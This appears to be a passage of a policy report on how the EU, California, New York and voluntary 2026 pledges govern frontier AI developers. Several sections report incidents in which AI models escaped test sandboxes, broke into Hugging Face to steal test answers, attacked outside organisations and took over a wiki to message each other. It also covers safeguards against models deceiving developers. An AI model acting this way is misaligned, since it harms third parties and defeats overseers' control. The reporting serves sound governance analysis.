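The European Commission's own assessment of the safety chapter is favourable. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers "have signed and are implementing" the code. The Commission has the companies' reports, so it is better placed to know than outsiders, but it has not published the evidence.

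Safety frameworks are the easiest documents to check. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. That total is weak evidence of the code's effect, because many of these companies were keeping their Seoul promises and had published before the code existed. xAI's overdue final framework appeared in August 2025, the month the Act's duties began and just after the company announced that it would sign the code's safety chapter. The timing suggests that the EU got xAI to publish when the Seoul deadline had not, although xAI was also facing criticism over Grok 4 at the time.

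Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training content, or none, by the time enforcement began, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In August 2026 the Commission wrote about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary or had ignored its informal questions. Only 22 companies, counting xAI, are on the list of signatories, so at least nine of the recipients have not signed the code. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so it is unclear whether any of the others have. The extra time allowed for older models might excuse some of the missing summaries, but not a failure to answer the questions.

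Nobody appears to have published a study that compares signatories with other companies, but SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks allow a rough comparison. The seven companies that signed the safety chapter average 21%, and the five that did not average 16%. The gap is probably due more to self-selection than to the code, because eleven of the twelve companies had a finished framework before the code appeared. Meta, which has not signed, also scored higher than five of the seven signatories, at 21%.

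Isolating the code's effect would be difficult even in a good study. Companies that refuse to sign the code are still subject to the Act, so comparing them with signatories could at best show what the code adds to the law. The comparison might not show even that, because the Commission suggests that non-signatories measure themselves against the code, which may change their conduct too.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

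The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a company, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the rules, gives incomplete or misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or fails to take measures the Commission has requested.

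The procedure usually starts with questions. If a company ignores them, the European Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply. It can also test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can be given as much access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model as the company's own employees have. The Commission can require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

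Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest, and a first look at the evidence suggests a breach.

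A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A promise to hire outside testers, for example, would then have legal consequences that it lacks in the code.

The AI Office has few staff to use these considerable powers. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before enforcement began. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel could matter a good deal because employees are often the only people who know that a company's report is wrong.

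The Commission also has to decide which risks to focus its limited resources on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that it should not devote everything to hacking and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. A large fine would probably anger the Trump administration, which has already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code.

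### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Besides the letters on copyright, the office asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the main concern was how these developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor the use of their models.

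By then two incidents had made security an urgent subject. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been taking a test in a closed environment. The Next Web reported that month that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

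Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Virkkunen did not name the recipients when speaking about the requests in October. Virkkunen said one subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

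In November the Commission pressed the two companies for more information, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies have signed the whole code. A formal investigation would be the first under the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

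### Whether the Act covers testing

Several lawyers argue that the Commission can't punish either company for what happened in these tests. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the Act's incident-reporting rules.

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that the Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, and that a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. On this reading, a developer could run a dangerous unreleased model in an insecure test environment and have no duties under these rules until it offered the model to European customers.

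The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as planned trials outside the laboratory. Neither company planned for its model to escape onto the internet, so the Commission would have a stronger case with other arguments than with this exclusion.

DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the OpenAI incident, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version of Sol with weaker safeguards, which was never on the market. That reply may depend on whether a model with weaker safeguards counts as a different model. DIGITAL SME's argument applies to Anthropic only if the Claude model involved was also on sale in Europe.

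The Act also imposes some duties before release. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission may not need to penalise the tests. A company that finds its model can break out of a closed environment has learned something about the risks of any similar model it sells. It must then account for this in its risk assessment for the released model, which the Act plainly covers. The November questions about what the companies changed after the incidents would suit such a case.

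OpenAI has not acted as though the Act's scope ends at the laboratory. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company filed the report with the Commission after its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to message one another. OpenAI did not concede by filing that the law required a report, and a cautious company might file one to stay on good terms with the regulator.

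The code cannot settle whether the Act covers these tests. Its safety chapter applies to a model's whole life, including development, so a signatory with a weak test environment may have broken its promises however the exemption is interpreted. But the code has no penalties of its own, and the Commission can only use a breach as evidence that a company has failed in its duties under the Act. If the courts decide that the Act does not cover these tests, the code's promises about them will be no more enforceable than those made in Seoul.

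## California and New York laws on published safety frameworks

The EU set legal duties for AI developers, then offered a voluntary code as one way to meet them. California instead started from documents companies were already writing. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them. If a company departs from its framework or misdescribes its conduct, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027.

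California's legislature justified SB 53 by finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public (bill findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

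This probably helped the bill to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests on some models before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Such a law changes little at first for a company that already had a good framework. It matters more when the company wants to drop an expensive safeguard. The Seoul commitments also called for companies to publish such changes and the reasons for them, but nobody could fine a company that didn't.

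### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

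Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer with efficient methods could build a very capable model and stay below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

The Act covers only catastrophic risks, so it does not require developers to address bias or ordinary fraud. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

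A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

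Developers also have duties that don't depend on what their framework contains. Anyone who releases a new frontier model must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

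The Act forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement does not break these rules if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover failing to follow the framework itself.

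SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees in other roles who discover a breach have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

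Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU AI Act. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and publishes no report on it would break the law but could not be fined under that clause.

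### How New York's law came to match

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law.

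New York's original law applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The amended law uses California's definitions instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier summary of the Act, lists two requirements that are not in the final law: a yearly audit by an independent third party and unredacted copies of the developer's safety protocol for state officials. The final law also omits whistleblower protections and has lower fines than the original proposal (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

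The texts of SB 53 and of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now compare as follows:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
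| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of internal risks | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous channel | No provision |
| Registration | No | Every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
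| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General |

California and New York require nearly identical frameworks, but only New York's law requires a company to describe its approach "in detail." *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the frameworks identical, but the difference could matter in court. A company that wrote two vague sentences about its capability thresholds could argue in California that it had described its approach, an argument that would be harder to make in New York.

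New York has also added ways to supervise developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules and may consider requiring further reports from them. Large developers must register with the office, identify their major owners and pay a share of its running costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. A research centre at Binghamton, with $55 million in funding, will help the office review frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, EconoTimes reports. These staff could partly make up for the loss of the audits, if they have the expertise to judge a framework and the authority to see more than the company publishes.

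### Anthropic's framework before and after SB 53

In 2025 Anthropic set out its approach to catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53. The latest edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) calls the policy "our voluntary framework".

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | One voluntary policy | A compliance framework for SB 53 and a voluntary policy | Separate |
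| Protecting model weights and handling incidents | Voluntary | In the compliance framework | Firmer |
| Pausing | A promise to pause training more capable models if safeguards fell short | A promise in the voluntary policy to consider pausing, depending on competitors | Vaguer |
| Outside review | The company "may" seek expert input before certain decisions | Sections of the voluntary policy on choosing reviewers, their access and the content of their reviews | More detailed |
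| Planning and reporting | No equivalent section | A safety roadmap and risk reports in the voluntary policy | New |

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework sets out tiers for evaluating models against these risks and explains the company's safeguards. Anthropic says much of the framework evolved from practices the company had followed for years, so the main change in those areas is that it can now be fined for breaking a promise.

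On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its firm promise to pause, in the first edition of its policy to appear after SB 53 took effect. It justified the change by pointing to competitors. The timing alone would suggest that the company was avoiding legal risk, but if it had feared only a fine, it could have kept the promise in its voluntary policy and left it out of the compliance framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it wouldn't follow. It also worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

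Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework gives Anthropic more freedom to change the policy, which it revises often. If the policy were the legal framework, SB 53 would require Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days of each material change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may fall under SB 53 even though it is labeled "voluntary". The Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the policy. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic must comply with both the policy and the document it has identified as its framework. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires one framework and that it has made clear which one that is.

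Even if Anthropic won that argument, it would risk violating the Act by publishing a false account of how it follows the voluntary policy. The Act covers a company's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls the document.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53 appeared less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier criticised companies over their Seoul promises, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

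The safeguards in question address misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that they are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. They are different from measures that stop customers from using a model for hacking.

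OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI interprets it as requiring these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in the model, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

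Both parts of OpenAI's answer have weaknesses. The company could have clarified the framework beforehand, but it published its interpretation alongside the release that depended on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

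However, OpenAI's classification was precautionary. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold in cybersecurity. If California fined companies for missing a safeguard after such a classification, other companies might wait for proof before classifying a model as dangerous.

A court would probably have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification explained the framework or changed it. OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days only if the clarification was a material change. OpenAI also stated in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". If the Midas Project's reading is right, this statement could count as misleading, but OpenAI could invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

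The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint since. Investigations can stay confidential for a long time, so the lack of an announcement does not mean the state accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

The same kind of safeguard came into question again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use of its models. This time the concern followed an actual failure of control, though the break-in alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had neglected a safeguard it had promised.

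### Do the laws reward vague promises?

California can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a lawyer advising the company would prefer vague commitments. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before every release it will commission an outside test of whether the new model can help someone make a biological weapon. If it skips the test, California can seek a fine, but the state would struggle to show a violation if the developer had promised only "appropriate" testing.

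OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows how precise promises expose a company. The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to a specific level of risk. If it had promised only to "consider" them, it would have had little to defend. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026 in response to the summer's incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). A good test of the objection will be whether the new rules keep these safeguards and how firmly they word them.

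So far, there is little evidence that the laws have led companies to make vaguer promises. OpenAI gave itself more room to respond to competitors in April 2025, and xAI deleted its capability thresholds that August, both before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic weakened a promise after the law took effect, but in a document it considers voluntary. Companies evidently had reasons to retreat from firm commitments before anyone could fine them, although the fear of a fine may still discourage them from making new ones.

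A vague framework also doesn't free a company from the law's other duties. The second developer in the example would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how far outsiders took part. If none did, customers and journalists could ask why, and the developer could be fined if it falsely claimed otherwise. The state could also argue that a framework with no real content doesn't meet the Act's requirement to describe the company's approach to the ten topics.

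These duties make poor testing harder to hide but do not forbid it. A developer can run a weak test, summarise it accurately and release the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company picks its own plan, communicates honestly about it and can change it as needed.

Outsiders may also have trouble catching a company that lies. SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The whistleblower rules are therefore more important than they may look, and because New York omits them, its new office depends more on what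 companies choose to submit.

Laws can also fail to cover some dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger California's incident-reporting rule, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The rule covers incidents that cause death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. An attack that only exposed another company's data would not normally have to be reported.

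This is one reason to let companies write part of the rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also defends SB 53's reliance on companies' expertise, but only if governments can check the companies' claims. It treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

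Independent audits would help verify whether companies follow their frameworks, but they would not make vague commitments more specific. Illinois will require such audits from 2027 under a similar law. Newsom's proposal of 18 November 2026 goes further by combining mandatory third-party oversight with baseline safety standards for developers (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If the legislature adopts specific standards, a company could no longer avoid them by leaving them out of its framework.

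## The pledges of autumn 2026

While American states were passing laws on frontier AI, the Trump administration asked developers to sign a pledge. On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. AI developers made three more sets of promises over the next ten weeks, and only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all four.

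| Pledge | Date | Companies | Legal power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None announced |
| Commitments to the UK Information Commissioner | 8 October | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | UK data protection law |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | None of its own |
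| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | None |

### Four layers of control

The Joint Commitment is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The name therefore does not mean that the accord covers only superhuman systems. Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social network, as one page of text and one of signatures.

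The wire story in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company agreed to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
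3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills in a closed environment. The first layer might be software that blocks internet connections and alerts staff if the model attempts one. The internal team would try to get past the block and see whether the alarm goes off, and the outside auditor would check the team's work. If the alarm failed, the board committee would hear about it and make sure someone repaired it.

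Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with published standards that apply to every company. Under the accord, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. If a company never thought to block one route to the internet, an auditor could truthfully report that all its controls work. Homewood and colleagues had described this gap between compliance and adequacy for reviews of safety frameworks.

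The accord is meant to give the public "confidence" in the technology, but none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. The 2023 White House commitments did include a public report on each significant new model. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

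### The first deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The news site Semafor reported the deadlines that day, and the White House published them in the evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI, which Elon Musk also runs.

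None of the deadlines has passed yet. The last column below lists what a company could publish to show it had met each deadline.

| Deadline | Commitment | Convincing public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its head, its starting date, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the scope of the work, and what the auditor may see |
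| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, or a summary specific enough to compare with a later incident |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The members, their ties to the company, the date, and the reports they received |

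Only the roadmap has to be announced, so a company could meet the other four deadlines without outsiders being able to tell.

Some press accounts made the deadlines sound firmer than they are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as binding and lists the controls as due by the end of January. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, requires only "minimum internal standards" by then, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" in a sentence quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). LaCasse also notes that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

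The order of the deadlines is awkward too. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At its first meetings, the committee may therefore have little to review except the company's own plans.

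Even so, dates are an improvement. After the Seoul deadline, outsiders could see within weeks which companies had missed it.

### What the companies already had

Some of the promised items existed before September, so a company may meet a deadline without changing anything. All six signatories had published safety frameworks by August 2025, and these cover part of the first layer. But a framework is a plan, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed only two of the six, Anthropic and Meta, as having put most of their safeguards into practice.

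OpenAI had versions of the other three layers: an internal Safety Advisory Group, a Safety and Security Committee that its board created in 2024, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which had tested its models. However, testing a model is different from assessing a company's controls. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so OpenAI might be able to count these organisations, but the December deadline refers only to an auditor.

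Anthropic had promised third-party audits but had apparently not completed one by July 2026. Google DeepMind had no mechanism for auditing its framework, so the second and third layers should require real changes at Google.

Anthropic and OpenAI had much higher governance scores than the other four signatories in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, the closest thing to a common baseline. This suggests that the accord requires more of those four, although the scores are based only on published documents.

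OpenAI's experience also suggests that having the right bodies is not enough. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that staff had raised security concerns months before the summer's break-ins and that OpenAI's leaders had not acted. According to Duball's summary of the report, executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. In the accord, the companies promised to "empower" an internal team, but the December deadline requires them only to "form" one. Forming a team is much easier, and would not have helped the OpenAI staff who raised concerns.

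It will also be hard to tell how much of what companies do next is due to the accord. Illinois will require independent audits from 2027, so a company that hires an auditor in December may be preparing for that law. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies explain what they would have done anyway, but neither the accord nor the deadlines require this.

### The argument over self-policing

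The accord covers training as well as deployment, which is a strong point because the summer's incidents happened while companies were testing models. The EU AI Act may exempt such tests, and California's reporting rule did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

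Supporters can also argue that a short agreement is easier to update than a statute, because the signatories can revise their standards whenever they meet. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. However, a law can require working controls and outside audits without specifying the technology, so the argument is better against detailed laws than against laws in general.

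Trump defended self-policing by saying that frontier models are very complex and that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. If so, that is also a problem for the accord, which depends on an outside auditor. If auditors can do the job, a government could hire people with the same skills.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The accord does not define independence, so a company could hire an auditor that earns most of its income from that company, or fill the committee with directors who are close to the chief executive.

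The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers published two days after the signing, also supports independent oversight if it is well designed. The board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, so it has experience overseeing a technology company, but also an interest in promoting this kind of oversight.

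Other critics think voluntary oversight is the wrong remedy. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, in which the public bears the harm. The accord does not address the race, and Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" Several signatories had been calling for slower development, but they made no promise about pace, and a safety team that wants to delay a release must still answer the objection that the company will lose ground to a competitor.

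Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it. The agencies Trump said could act if people misuse AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead their customers and so would be an obvious agency to pursue a broken public promise.

State law may fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk. If a large developer falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the state could seek a penalty. A company that openly admitted missing the deadline would not face that charge, so the law encourages companies to be honest about the accord more than it encourages them to follow it.

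### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine companies signed a declaration in Paris with the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. The United States did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

Much of the text, which is available as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), concerns cooperation between governments, such as comparable methods for evaluating models and early warnings of serious incidents. But it also contains promises by companies. Developers of frontier models commit to:

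- disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks;
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk;
- have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use;
- work on a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight.

The promise about shutting down models is the firmest. It isn't qualified by "where appropriate", and it covers a company's internal use of its models as well as products on the market. An outsider could ask each signatory whether it has a shutdown mechanism and when it last tested it. The promise on outside testing applies only "where appropriate" and must also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could cite the second phrase to justify carrying on as before.

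The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test results and red-teaming methods. This would make it easier to compare companies than it is with the essays they send to the OECD. The declaration sets no date for either step and puts no one in charge of checking. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, although by June one of its signatories, Mistral, had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

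### The Information Commissioner's commitments

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, got commitments from a wider range of companies than the White House did. On 8 October it announced that ten AI developers had changed, or agreed to change, how they handle personal data. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights over their data, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

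The ICO told developers that train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis for doing so, be open about it, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. These are closer to legal duties than to new promises, because the regulator can fine a company under data protection law whether or not the company has made a commitment. The ICO also said it would monitor progress and intervene where organisations proceed "without adequate safeguards".

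That threat is credible because the ICO has already opened formal investigations into X and xAI over their use of personal data in the Grok chatbot and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images. xAI signed the White House accord but is not among the ten companies that made commitments to the ICO.

DeepSeek is among them, although it signed neither the Seoul commitments nor any part of the EU's code. Its inclusion fits the idea that a regulator with legal powers can reach companies that would not volunteer, but one company is weak evidence, and DeepSeek may simply find privacy notices easier to change than safety tests. Self-selection is also less of a problem here, because the ICO approached the developers instead of waiting for volunteers.

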